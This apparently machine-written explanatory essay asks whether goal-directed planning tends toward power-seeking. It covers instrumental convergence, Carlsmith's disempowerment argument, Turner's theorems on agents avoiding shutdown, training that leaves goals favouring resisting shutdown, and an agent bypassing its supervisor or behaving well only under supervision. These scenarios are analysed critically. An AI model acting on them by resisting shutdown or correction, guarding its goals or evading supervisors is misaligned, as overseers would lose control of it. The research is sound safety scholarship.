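# Does goal-directed planning tend toward power-seeking and concentrated control?

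## What the question asks and the terms it needs

In writing about artificial intelligence (AI) and government, power-seeking is an agent's tendency to gather the means of reaching its goal, including control over other people. Warnings about it come from two literatures. The first belongs to AI research and decision theory, the mathematical study of choice. Its central idea is instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals have reason to seek the same means, such as survival, resources and power. The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated this thesis in 2012. The second literature is the political critique of central planning. Its best-known author, the economist Friedrich Hayek, argued that planning a whole society around one system of goals requires a single planning authority.

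Both warnings start from the same kind of situation. In one example, a ministry has to deliver a set tonnage of steel under a national plan. Coal arrives late because a different ministry runs the railways, and skilled workers keep leaving for better jobs. Running the railways would help, and so would a rule against changing jobs. In another, a software agent, a program that carries out long tasks on its own, has to clear a company's backlog of customer complaints by Friday. It can't open half the records it needs, and a supervisor has to approve each refund by hand. Wider access would help, and so would a way around the supervisor. Neither the ministry nor the agent set out to rule over anyone. The dispute is about how far such a planner goes once it finds that more control would help.

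### Goals, means and a small calculation

Planning is choosing actions by predicting their results and ranking those results against a goal. A planner values a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps with something else. The same goal can be final for one planner and instrumental for another. Steel may be a ministry's final goal, while the cabinet above it wants steel only for bridges and guns. Philosophers also use "means" more broadly than most people do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), a means can cause an end, be part of it, or prevent something that would have prevented it, and it counts even if it has only some chance of helping. Removing a supervisor who might say no to a plan is therefore a means to the plan's goal.

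To compare actions with uncertain results, decision theorists use expected utility, the average value of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the software agent has a 70 per cent chance of clearing the backlog with the access it already has. It could instead spend the first morning asking for access to all the records. If the request succeeds, its chance of finishing rises to 95 per cent. If the request fails, the lost morning reduces that chance to 50 per cent. Give a cleared backlog the value 1 and failure the value 0, and suppose such requests succeed four times in five. Asking then has an expected utility of 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.86, against 0.70 for starting work immediately, so an agent that maximises expected utility asks. If requests succeed only three times in ten, the expected utility of asking falls to 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.635, so the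 agent starts work immediately. Access would be just as useful to it in the second case, but the chance of getting it is too low to justify losing the morning.

Treating a planner this way is a substantive assumption, as the philosopher Christian Tarsney acknowledges in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). Tarsney also notes that it leaves the agent's goals open, since any ranking of outcomes will fit. The assumption is probably less plausible for a ministry, whose officials want different things and bargain among themselves.

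Much of the formal work on power-seeking uses a model with a longer horizon, the Markov decision process, in which an agent takes actions to move between states and collects a reward in each one. What happens next depends only on the present state and the action the agent takes there. In the standard version the process never ends, and later rewards count for a bit less than earlier ones. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 a day with narrow access and 2 a day with wide access, loses one whole day's reward in moving from narrow to wide, and values a reward nine tenths as much for each day it has to wait. Staying put is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ..., which adds up to 10. Moving is worth nothing on the first day and 18 over all the later days, so the agent does better by moving.

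### What makes a conception of the good fixed

A planner's conception of the good is a ranking of outcomes from better to worse. It is fixed when the planner treats the ranking as settled and not open to correction by others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Common Good* describes the common good as a shared standpoint from which citizens argue about which facilities to build and keep, based on what they owe one another as members of a community. Classical utilitarians instead use the sum of pleasure over pain, which makes no reference to any such relationship. A planner using the utilitarian standard can score a policy without consulting anybody, which makes the standard easy to hold as fixed, but the planner doesn't have to hold it that way. A utilitarian minister can let voters or a court overrule her, and a party that often appeals to the common good can refuse to discuss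 what it consists of.

A goal can be fixed without being unlimited, though people often confuse the two. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. However rigid that goal was, hoarding resources would be irrational because it would delay the milk. Richard Ngo and colleagues similarly argue in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) that survival is useful to an agent sent to fetch coffee only until it finishes the task, whereas an agent with a broadly scoped goal would have subgoals on a much larger scale. The arithmetic above gives the same result. If the job lasts a single day, the agent that spends the day widening its access earns nothing, while the one that stays put earns 1. The ministry is a more awkward case. This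 year's tonnage is a limited target, but if a new target arrives every January, control of the railways remains useful, and in practice the ministry plans like an agent with no stopping point.

Being certain of a view is also different from holding it fixed. A civil servant may feel sure that the minister has the priorities wrong and still carry out the minister's instructions. A planning board may privately doubt that heavy industry should come before housing, yet keep that order fixed by shutting out everyone who proposes changing it.

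Most of the formal models assume that an agent's goals are fixed. Tarsney, following standard practice, assumes agents who are certain that their utilities will not change and that they will keep maximising them. No one in the model has the authority to revise those utilities, so applying a theorem about such agents to a planner who accepts correction requires a further argument.

### Power to do things and power over people

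Power, in the broad sense, is the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes. Alexander Turner and colleagues, in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), formalise it as the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals. For Tarsney, an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. Two positions are easiest to compare when an agent in the stronger one can do everything it could do in the weaker one and more, as when the complaints agent gets to read more records without losing any other ability. Many real changes add some abilities and remove others, as when a ministry swaps its mines for the railways, and then there may be no fact about which position is more powerful.

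The definition of power matters because a careless one settles the argument in advance. Gallow notes that if "power" means the ability to pursue your own ends without incurring costs, then power is useful by definition, but only in the sense that cost-free birthday candles are useful. If power instead means having more options, the claim that it is useful has some content and could be false. For example, a longer menu takes longer to choose from, and having more options than other people can cause resentment.

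Unlike much of political theory, none of these definitions mentions other people. Max Weber defined power as the probability of carrying out one's own will within a social relationship "despite resistance", which makes it power over people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* gives this as the classic formulation. The definition is still disputed, and *The Grammar of Social Power* (Abizadeh, 2023) describes two rival camps, one that reduces all social power to power over others and another that starts from the power to bring about outcomes.

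Tarsney has an example that separates the two senses. Some friends are ordering a pizza together. They all prefer mushrooms and green peppers, but they are so meek that if any one of them suggested different toppings, the rest would go along. Each of them therefore has absolute power over the order in Tarsney's sense, since each can bring about any possible pizza with certainty. They all have this power at once without reducing anyone else's, so power of this kind is not inherently rivalrous. Tarsney recognizes that this depends on the friends' shared tastes and meekness. If they wanted different toppings and wouldn't give way, one friend could get their preferred pizza only if the others lacked the power to stop them. Power would then be at least partly rivalrous, and seeking it would mean, to some extent, disempowering other people.

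Each of the two opening cases contains both kinds. The software agent can gain permission to read more records without anyone losing anything, but when it finds a way around the supervisor, the supervisor loses the ability to refuse a refund. A ministry that opens a new coal mine increases what it can do. A ministry that forbids steelworkers to leave also increases what it can do, but it does so by limiting what the steelworkers can do.

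### Domination

The Romans used *dominatio* for the relationship that made a slave dependent on a master's will, however much latitude the master allowed. The political philosopher Philip Pettit builds on that usage in *Domination and Subordination* (2026). In his account, a person suffers domination in a choice when another agent has the power to interfere in it at will, or more or less at will. Pettit defines interference as removing an option, replacing it with a different one (by attaching a penalty, for instance), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these.

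In Pettit's account, an agent dominates people if it has unchecked power over them, even if it never uses that power. His example is an employer who could fire a worker for speaking out about the government but lets the worker talk freely at election time. In Pettit's terms, the worker has latitude but still lacks liberty, because the employer ultimately decides. Older writers called such power "arbitrary". Pettit uses the word descriptively, to mean something like "unchecked", so one can say that an agent dominates without first deciding whether it acts badly. A planner's good intentions therefore don't count as a check, because the people subject to the planner don't control those intentions.

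For Pettit, domination becomes clearly objectionable when it reaches the basic liberties, such as managing your own affairs, changing where you live or entering contracts. He does not ask for total insulation from other people, only enough security for people to look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. He allows that social norms can sometimes provide that security where the law does not. By this standard, a steel ministry that can forbid people to change jobs raises a much more serious concern than one that can only reschedule a coal train.

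Dorothea Gädeke, in *Does a Mugger Dominate?*, argues that the idea of domination as a capacity to interfere is ambiguous, because one reading is far too broad to capture the social reality of domination and the other reduces to a view about interference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) credits Keith Dowding with the related worry that some coalition of other people could always stop you from doing what you want, so everyone would seem to be dominated all the time. Pettit and Christian List reply that a group dominates only if it is organised to act as a single agent, a condition that a ministry plainly meets.

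It is harder to say whether software can dominate anyone. Pettit holds that a dominating agent must be aware of its power to interfere, and it is not obvious what would count as awareness in a program. Algorithms already set workloads and penalties for some warehouse workers, who typically cannot contest the decisions. Pettit's defenders would usually reply that the firm dominates the workers through the algorithm. That reply gets weaker as the firm has less control over what the software does.

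### Four claims

With these terms in hand, the charge that planning leads to power-seeking comes apart into four claims.

- The usefulness claim: having power would help the agent reach its goal.
- The pursuit claim: the agent would choose to seek power once it had counted the costs, risks and alternatives.
- The domination claim: the agent would take that power from others against their will.
- The concentration claim: the process would end with lasting control in one or a few hands.

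The domination claim concerns how an agent gets its power, whereas domination in Pettit's sense is an ongoing relation between parties. The two usually occur together, but an employer who dominates a worker may have acquired the power to fire him through a contract he freely signed.

The example of money shows how easily one claim can hold while the next fails. Gallow says that being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but that he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take and he might fail anyway. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, writes that he does pursue money, through a monthly salary, but would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. In a town where nobody had such scruples,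 residents would rob the bank and then one another, but the money would change hands by force every week without ever settling in one place. Lasting concentration needs something more, perhaps an advantage that grows with size or a position from which no one can dislodge the holder.

How firmly Thorstad's kind of refusal holds depends on whether a reason to pursue a goal is always a reason to take the necessary means, which philosophers dispute. Suppose a college can reform its policy only by unanimous vote, and one old don blocks every change, so that killing him is a necessary means to reform. Some philosophers say the reason for reform is also a reason to kill him, though other reasons vastly outweigh it. Others say it gives no reason at all to kill him. If the first view is right, a planner might have a goal important enough to outweigh its scruples.

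Thorstad draws similar distinctions. He splits Bostrom's thesis into Goal Realization, which says that certain things would raise the chances of achieving many different goals, and Goal Pursuit, which says that many intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. He then adds Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, which says that they would pursue them to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity. This last claim doesn't separate domination from concentration, which is reasonable in a discussion of human extinction and similar outcomes. The distinction matters for planned economies, however, because a ministry can coerce many people and still lose its powers at the next reshuffle. Control can also become concentrated without anyone seizing it. If the diners in Tarsney's example let the same person choose the toppings every week, that person ends up controlling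 the order.

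## The case that almost any goal makes power worth having

The claim that power is useful for almost any goal began as an informal argument and was later partly formalized in mathematics. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out the informal argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argued that an advanced AI system would tend to protect itself, guard its goals against change, improve its own abilities and gather resources, more or less regardless of what its builders made it for. He called these tendencies "drives", meaning things a system will tend to do unless somebody takes specific steps against them, rather than urges.

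Bostrom gave the idea its usual form in 2012. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, by Turner and colleagues, quotes his claim that there are several instrumental values whose "attainment would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized", and that this holds "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". Bostrom infers that these values are "likely to be pursued by a broad spectrum of situated intelligent agents". In the original sentence, only the word "implying" connects the claim that these values are useful to the claim that agents are likely to pursue them.

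Bostrom's list of convergent means, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), follows Omohundro's closely. It includes self-preservation, because an agent can usually do more for its goal if it is still around to work on it. It also includes better thinking, better technology and more resources, which help with most goals. The least obvious item is goal-content integrity, which means preventing changes to the goal itself. Suppose the cabinet may order the steel ministry to build housing next year. The order would reduce steel output, so a ministry that ranked outcomes by tonnage would try to stop it, however good the cabinet's reasons were. If Bostrom is right, a planner that has a ranking of outcomes has an instrumental reason to keep that ranking from changing.

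A goal can make power worth having even if it has nothing to do with people. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, imagined an agent tasked with proving the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem about prime numbers. The agent might rationally turn the whole planet, including everyone on it, into computers.

### From useful power to human disempowerment

Minsky's story skips many steps. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) spelled them out as six premises, each assuming the earlier ones are true.

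1. By 2070 it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand what gaining power over people would lead to.
2. Companies and governments have strong incentives to build them.
3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways turn out to be much harder to build than systems that will, but that still look attractive enough to deploy.
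4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways and cause enormous damage, on the order of a trillion dollars in total.
5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, an event that drastically cuts the value of the futures open to humanity.

Carlsmith gave the first three premises probabilities of 65, 80 and 40 per cent, which multiply to about 21 per cent. He put the whole argument at roughly 5 per cent, which implies a probability of about one in four for the last three premises together, given the first three. In May 2022 he raised the overall figure to more than 10 per cent. He describes these numbers as highly unstable, and they are most useful for showing where he thinks the argument could fail.

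Premises 3 and 4 rest on his own version of instrumental convergence, which is narrower than Bostrom's. It covers only strategically aware planners with something wrong in their objectives, and it predicts that by default they will also seek power in ways their designers didn't intend. His example of misbehavior without power-seeking is a system that runs an electrical grid and, in certain storms, wrongly sends electricity only to town A. That could do a lot of harm, but the system would be seeking power only if it did something like hack into extra computers to plan the routing, or resist when engineers tried to take it off the grid.

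Carlsmith expects the second kind of behaviour to follow from the first because power is useful for achieving objectives almost by definition. To avoid seeking power, the grid system would have to understand how more control would help town A, yet consistently reject every plan that used it. He treats the link between the two kinds of behaviour as an empirical question and accepts that training might produce such a system, but he thinks this combination of understanding and restraint would be delicate.

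He also points to a simple case where agents discovered the value of resources without being directly rewarded for it. OpenAI trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable blocks and ramps. It rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them. Both sides learned to take control of the objects. The hiders also learned to lock away ramps they had no use for, because the seekers could use them to climb over the hiders' defences. In a contest, a resource can be worth taking just to keep it from someone else, which partly supports the domination claim.

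Carlsmith does not argue, though, that control would become concentrated. Premise 5 concerns the combined effect of all power-seeking systems, however many there are, and he says he focuses less than some other writers on scenarios where one actor comes to dominate the world. Humans could lose control to thousands of rival systems, none of which controlled the others.

### Measuring power by what an agent could achieve

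Turner and colleagues made the usefulness claim precise in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* by defining the power of a position separately from the choices of an ideal agent, then working out when the two go together. Their setting is the Markov decision process. For a given reward function R, which assigns a reward to every state, the optimal value V*(s) is the total discounted reward that an agent collects from state s onward if it plays perfectly. A state can be excellent for one reward function and useless for another, so they average over many of them:

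POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

Here γ is the discount rate, the fraction of its value that a reward keeps for each step the agent waits. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in state s and can't control that reward. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns a total over an endless future into something like an average per step. Without it, the result would grow indefinitely as γ approached 1.

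Suppose, for example, that the agent stands in a corridor with a single room leading off it, and it can stay in that room for good at a reward of 0.8 a day. With γ = 0.9, the future rewards are worth 0.72 + 0.648 + ... = 7.2, and multiplying by 0.1/0.9 gives 0.8 again. With several rooms off the corridor, the agent would walk into the best one, so the corridor's POWER is the best daily reward within reach, averaged over all the reward functions under consideration.

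### Three doors

Now suppose the agent starts in a hall with three one-way doors, which lead to separate corridors with one, two and three rooms. The agent picks a door and then a room, and stays in that room for good. Each room's reward is a number between 0 and 1, drawn independently with every value equally likely. The agent knows all the rewards, and it is so patient that only the final room matters to it.

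Each of the six rooms is equally likely to be the best, so the best room is behind the first door with probability 1/6, the second with probability 2/6 and the third with probability 3/6. Two independently drawn rewards both fall below a value x with probability x², and three do with probability x³, so the best of n rooms has an average reward of n/(n + 1).

| Door | Rooms behind it | Chance that it is the best choice | Average best reward (POWER of its corridor) |
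|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| Second | 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Third | 3 | 1/2 | 3/4 |

So the corridor with the most options has the most POWER, and the agent is also most likely to choose it. This illustrates the usefulness claim, but two features of the example limit what we can conclude from it.

First, the two columns on the right grow at very different rates. The third door is three times as likely as the first to be best, but its POWER is only 50% higher. In this model, each added option raises POWER, but by less than the one before. A fourth room in the third door's corridor would raise POWER from 0.75 to 0.80, and a hundred rooms would bring it to about 0.99. If keeping the fourth room available reduced the agent's reward by more than 0.05 a day, it wouldn't be worthwhile on average.

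Second, the agent already knows which room it wants, and it goes through the third door when that room is there, which is half the time. It doesn't go there to have three options, since the other two rooms are worth nothing to it. Someone who didn't know the agent's goal should bet on the third door, but that is only a prediction about where agents end up. An agent that was unsure of its own future tasks would have a different sort of reason to choose that door, since it might need the other rooms.

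### What "most" means, and why shutdown loses

Uniform, independent rewards are a very specific assumption, so Turner and colleagues count permutations instead. Any six different numbers can be assigned as rewards to the six rooms in 720 ways. Whatever the numbers are, the largest is behind the first door in 120 of these assignments, behind the second in 240 and behind the third in 360. The paper's statements about "most" reward functions are based on counts of this kind. One option beats another for most reward functions if, however the reward values are chosen, it is the better option in at least as many of their possible assignments as the other is.

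This is a weaker sense of "most" than the everyday one, since a tie is enough, although the theorems also give conditions under which the smaller option can't tie in every case. By this count, the third door beats each of the other two individually but ties with them combined, 360 to 360. The count also weights every reshuffling equally, though the paper acknowledges that some reward functions may be likelier than others in practice, since AI designers usually try to specify good ones.

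Their first main theorem is that states with more options have more POWER for most distributions of reward functions. "More options" means that the states can be relabelled so that every course worth taking from the weaker position matches a course available from the stronger one. The proof uses a swap. If a reward function makes the first corridor more valuable than the third, swapping the reward of the first corridor's only room with that of a room in the third makes the third more valuable. The swap never turns two different reward functions into the same one, so for every reward function that favours the first corridor, there is at least one that favours the third. The same pairing works for distributions of reward functions.

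The qualifier "for most distributions" is needed because a state's POWER depends on which goals are averaged. If the only goal considered were to be switched off, being switched off would have the highest possible POWER.

Under a second theorem, if the futures possible after one action include a copy of those possible after another, and some further conditions hold, the first action tends to lead to more POWER and tends to be optimal. For instance, a robot crossing a room with a vase in it will tend not to break the vase straight away, since breaking it only removes options. The theorem holds at every discount rate, but the copy must be exact, and Turner and colleagues concede that such symmetries are hard to find.

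For shutdown, "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" uses a more widely applicable result about agents that maximise their average reward over the long run. Only the place where such an agent eventually settles affects that average, and these agents tend to settle in whichever part of the environment contains more places to settle. Shutdown is a state with no exits, so it counts as one place. If the hall had a fourth door leading straight to shutdown, and shutdown had its own reward like any room, there would be 5,040 ways to assign the seven rewards. Shutdown would get the largest reward in 720 of them, or one in seven. In the video game Pac-Man, walking into a ghost leads to one "game over" screen, whereas staying alive leaves thousands of long-run patterns open, so most reward functions favour staying alive, including ones that don't resemble the game's own scoring.

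By this count, however, shutdown is no different from the other six rooms, each of which is also best in just one case in seven. The theorem equally implies that a robot will tend not to end up idling in the exact centre of a room. But a robot can pass through the centre of a room on its way to somewhere better, whereas it can't leave shutdown, so it tends to avoid shutdown completely. The paper concludes that agents of this kind would generally stop people from deactivating them if they were physically able to.

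### When more power is a detour

These theorems allow for ideal agents that move toward less POWER, and Turner and colleagues give an example. In a small environment with uniformly distributed rewards, one action leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and is optimal with probability 1/3, while another leads to a state with POWER 2/3 and is optimal with probability 2/3.

An example with three rooms in a row gives the same numbers. One-way doors lead from the first room to the second and from the second to the third, and the agent can stay in any room. It can enter the first room through the front entrance or the second through a side entrance. The front entrance leaves all three rooms within reach, which gives it a POWER of 3/4, compared with 2/3 for the side entrance. But two times out of three, the best room is the second or third, and entering at the front wastes a day in a worse room. The agent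 should therefore choose the more powerful position only when the first room is the best.

The two measures differ because POWER is an average, so it depends on how much the extra option is worth, whereas the chance of being optimal depends only on how often that option is best. They agree when the agent faces a fork, where two actions lead to separate sets of final destinations and one set contains a copy of the other. The three doors were such a fork, since nobody could cross from one corridor to another. The paper suggests that such forks are reasonably common wherever actions are irreversible. The argument for gathering power now is weaker when an agent can gather it later or reach its goal by a direct route.

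*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022), the doctoral thesis that collects this work, includes the counterexample under the heading "Seeking Power can be a detour". In the introduction, Turner still predicts that most possible formal objectives would lead a highly intelligent AI to take over the world, and he puts the chance that unaligned AI wipes out humanity within fifty years at about 70 per cent. He adds that the thesis does not make the full case for that figure. The theorems don't supply it either, because they contain no probabilities for what developers will build.

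Another complication is that POWER assumes perfect play. Some ticket would win the lottery, but it seems wrong to say that a person buying a ticket has the power to win. Turner and colleagues therefore define a second measure of what an agent could achieve with the best plan it knows. In their example, an agent can in principle reach five final states, but two are hidden among astronomically many useless actions. With uniform rewards, its power by this second measure is 1/2 when it knows nothing, 3/4 once it can find three of the five, and 5/6 when it can find them all. An agent therefore gains power by learning how the world works, much as Omohundro and Bostrom said it would.

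### Resources and other people

The agent in all these examples acts alone. Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents, but they state that they don't yet formally understand whether, when or why seeking POWER disempowers anybody else. Their theorems therefore show a good deal about how useful power is to an agent, but almost nothing about whether that agent would dominate others.

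*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, an earlier paper by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares (2015), comes closer to addressing concentrated control. It divides the world into regions in which an agent's actions use up or yield resources. The agent cares about what happens in some regions and is indifferent to others. In this model, the agent generally takes resources from the regions it is indifferent to and uses them in the ones it cares about. The result requires that the agent can extract more resources from such a region than it uses to extract them, and that extra resources help it achieve its goal elsewhere.

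If people live in the neglected region, the agent could trade with them. On this view, it would do so only if taking everything would be too risky or use too many resources, or if its goal ruled out seizure. The model thus supports the domination claim only for an agent that is strong compared with its neighbours and does not value them. No theorem about resources can establish whether AI systems will be in that position.

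### Agents that don't optimise

Real systems rarely find the best possible policy, so a theorem about optimal policies might not apply to them. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli replace optimality with a much weaker condition. They consider a decision-making procedure with an adjustable setting, such as a utility function that assigns a number to each outcome. The procedure is retargetable if, whenever a setting makes it choose from a small set of outcomes, shuffling that setting can make it choose from a larger set instead. Their central theorem is that if n distinct shuffles do this, at least n times as many settings favour the larger set as favour the smaller.

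Their illustration reduces Pac-Man to three endings, in which the player dies to a ghost, eats a cherry or eats an apple. There are six ways to assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to these endings. An agent that picks the ending with the highest utility dies in the two cases where death is worth 10 and lives in the other four. An agent that picks the lowest also lives in four of the six. A satisficer chooses at random among endings above some utility threshold. With a threshold of 3, it always lives in two cases and has an even chance of living in the other four, so death is never the more likely result. Similar results hold for agents that only lean toward better outcomes, and for quantilizers, which choose at random from the top fraction of their options.

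The tendency looks very robust because it persists when an agent stops optimising hard. It also appears in an agent that ignores utility and picks one of the three endings at random. That agent isn't pursuing anything, yet it survives two times out of three, and Turner and Tadepalli count it as retargetable too. For all these agents, more of the possible endings require staying alive. The theorem shows how often agents of a given type take the route with more endings, but we need separate grounds for thinking that any of them takes it for the sake of power.

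Whether a system tends to seek power also depends on what it is choosing between. The paper's example is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player begins on a platform above a ladder and has five possible moves. Suppose that climbing down the ladder is the only first move that doesn't lead to death. If we can retarget a system only from one first move to another, it will pick one of the other four under most settings, and die. If we can retarget it across final outcomes, it will climb down under most settings, since nearly all the outcomes require it to survive the first move. The prediction of power-seeking therefore applies to systems that choose by distant results, as the earlier definition of planning requires.

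Turner and Tadepalli speculate that the tendency will get stronger as AI improves. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, explored so poorly that it never left the game's first room under any of the reward settings they considered, which gave fixed rewards for items such as keys and swords. It never encountered the sword in a later room, so nobody could retarget it toward the sword by changing the rewards. A better explorer will fetch the sword if the sword earns more reward than the key. In 2022 they thought that training an agent was safe for a similar reason, because agents of the time couldn't learn the long sequences of actions needed to resist their designers. They also list several cases where their results shouldn't cause concern, including an AI whose aims match human interests and one whose decisions nobody can retarget.

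### Agents shaped by training

Developers train a system until it behaves well, rather than picking its goal at random from all possible goals. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) argue in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* that this training would still leave many goals that make shutdown unattractive. They consider every reward function for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal, and call these the training-compatible goal set. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so wanting the coin and wanting to reach the end fit the training equally well. When testers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

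Krakovna and Kramar then put the trained agent in a new situation where it can accept shutdown or avoid it. The agent never visited the states that lie ahead during training, so their rewards had no effect on its behaviour there, and one can shuffle them without leaving the training-compatible set. If a compatible goal makes shutdown the best choice, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent can keep revisiting makes the agent prefer that state, because it can now collect the large reward repeatedly rather than only once. With n such states available, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown, so with nine states the share is at least nine in ten.

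The swap works only if the repeated visits are worth more than a single immediate one, which depends on how patient the agent is. With a discount rate of 0.9, a state where the agent can stay forever meets this condition if it can be reached within 22 steps. Beyond that, the delay cancels out the benefit of staying. A more patient agent has more states that meet the condition, so a larger share of its possible goals favor avoiding shutdown.

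Krakovna and Kramar list the proof's many assumptions themselves. The agent must learn a goal, and training must pick that goal at random from the compatible set, with every member equally likely. No reward can be negative, which excludes an agent that would find every remaining state worse than being off. The agent must also be unable to get from the new situation back to any state it has seen before. That last condition fits some accidents and deliberate tests, but it poorly describes an office assistant whose paperwork varies slightly from day to day. Tarsney argues that results which depend on such substantial assumptions can give only limited support to Bostrom's thesis. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, and Gallow also raise objections.

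The random draw is probably the weakest of the assumptions, though people disagree about which way it errs. Carlsmith expects training to select strongly against power-seeking that supervisors can see, and perhaps against the thinking that leads to it. If so, a random draw exaggerates the danger. Ngo and colleagues argue in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* that training would reinforce goals that motivate power-seeking. A capable system with such a goal would protect it by behaving well for as long as it expected supervisors to penalise anything else. Its good behaviour would earn high reward, which would strengthen the goal.

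## The case that useful power need not be pursued

An agent that would benefit from having power may still have no good reason to pursue it, just as Gallow has no good reason to spend years trying, and perhaps failing, to become a billionaire. Some reply that the comparison fails because a superintelligent agent could acquire wealth and technology at little cost. Gallow answers that a cost is simply something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says the costs will be low is already assuming something about the agent's desires. Bostrom can't easily make that assumption, because his argument rests on the orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could be combined with more or less any final goal. But Gallow's answer works better for an agent's dislike of pursuing power than for its risk of failure, because an agent that is good at getting things will fail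 less often, whatever it wants.

### Choosing with random desires

Gallow grants Bostrom two premises that he thinks people could fairly dispute. One is that a superintelligent agent would have desires at all. The other is that, unless somebody designs those desires carefully, we should treat them as a random draw from all possible desires. He then asks which acts the agent would probably choose, assuming it maximises expected utility. He assigns each way the world could turn out a number for how well it satisfies the agent. Each number has the same expected value, is as likely to fall a given distance above that value as below it, and is independent of the others.

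In a single choice between two acts, the agent is equally likely to prefer either one. Suppose one act would win the agent a fortune and the other would leave it penniless. For every set of desires that favours the fortune, there is an equally likely set that favours poverty, formed by reflecting the value of each outcome about the average.

With a third act available, the agent may no longer be equally likely to choose each one. Suppose two acts have certain results and the third leads to a coin toss between two further worlds. The value of the coin toss is the average of two random numbers, so it tends to fall near the middle. The agent chooses an act only if it is better than both others, and a middling value seldom is. If the numbers follow a bell curve, the coin toss is the best act about 30 per cent of the time and each certain act about 35 per cent. Gallow's first bias is therefore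 towards acts that leave less to chance. The bias is limited, because even an act so uncertain that its value is always close to average will be the best when both others are below average, which happens a quarter of the time. In general, Gallow shows that each of n available acts has a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ of being chosen.

This bias has no obvious connection with the items on Bostrom's list. Gallow thinks that an agent that improves its own thinking leaves, if anything, more to chance, because it can't foresee what it will choose once it is smarter. A plan to exterminate humanity might also leave a lot to chance, since the result would depend on how people responded.

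The second bias is towards keeping one's desires. Suppose an agent can either keep its present desires and then choose between two prizes, or adopt new desires that will make it take the first prize. Keeping its desires lets it choose the better of two possible worlds, while changing them leaves it with only one. If the values it places on these three worlds come from the same distribution, changing its desires is best only one time in three, so it keeps them two times in three. Gallow accepts that an agent like this may be unlikely to let people shut it down in order to change what it wants. He calls desire preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, though he can construct cases where changing a goal is the best way to achieve it.

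The third bias is towards choices that leave more options open for later. Suppose an agent sees ten prizes, one a day, and the game ends when it takes one. The first prize is the best of the ten only one time in ten, so the agent will usually wait. Philosophers disagree about how a rational agent should handle a series of choices. A "resolute" agent picks the best complete plan and sticks to it, whereas a "sophisticated" agent predicts what its future self will do and chooses its first step accordingly. Gallow finds the bias in both, although it may differ in size.

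The third bias, towards options that open up more later choices, need not be a bias towards survival or power. In Gallow's counterexample, an agent can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Because playing opens up more later choices, a resolute agent with random desires is much more likely to play than to take the safe option. A sophisticated agent is more cautious, but the bias still favours playing. Futures without humans might also contain fewer choices, since other thinking agents keep forcing the agent to make decisions.

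Gallow also points out that an outcome can be more likely than another and still be unlikely. People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't say either. Similarly, an agent could be somewhat more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening, yet still be unlikely to exterminate humanity.

### What an agent has to care about

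The roulette case depends on Gallow's modelling assumption that being alive after one round and being alive after two are different worlds, with unrelated values for the agent. An agent that wanted only to make steel would make the same steel in both, so it would take the safe option.

Gallow defends the assumption by distinguishing "small worlds", which leave out how the agent got there, from "grand worlds", which include it. He argues that real agents live in the grand world and might care about the route. An agent that loves calculating the digits of π might rather keep calculating than stop to break up humanity for raw material. This is a fair warning against assuming that agents are indifferent to the route, but his condition that the agent's values for different worlds are independent goes much further. It implies that learning the agent is delighted by a world with a million tonnes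 of steel would tell us nothing about how it ranks an otherwise identical world where it bought the ore from a different mine.

Few things we would call goals are so lacking in pattern. A goal usually picks out a few features of the world and ignores the rest, so the same tools can serve it in many situations. Gallow's failure to find a bias towards survival or resources is therefore partly due to his considering agents whose desires have no pattern. His result still counts against any argument that claims to assume nothing about what agents want, and he reads Bostrom's argument that way. Gallow also says he knows of no natural way to assign probabilities to all the decisions an agent could face, so his second and third biases hold in many cases rather than on average.

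### Whether rationality requires keeping a goal

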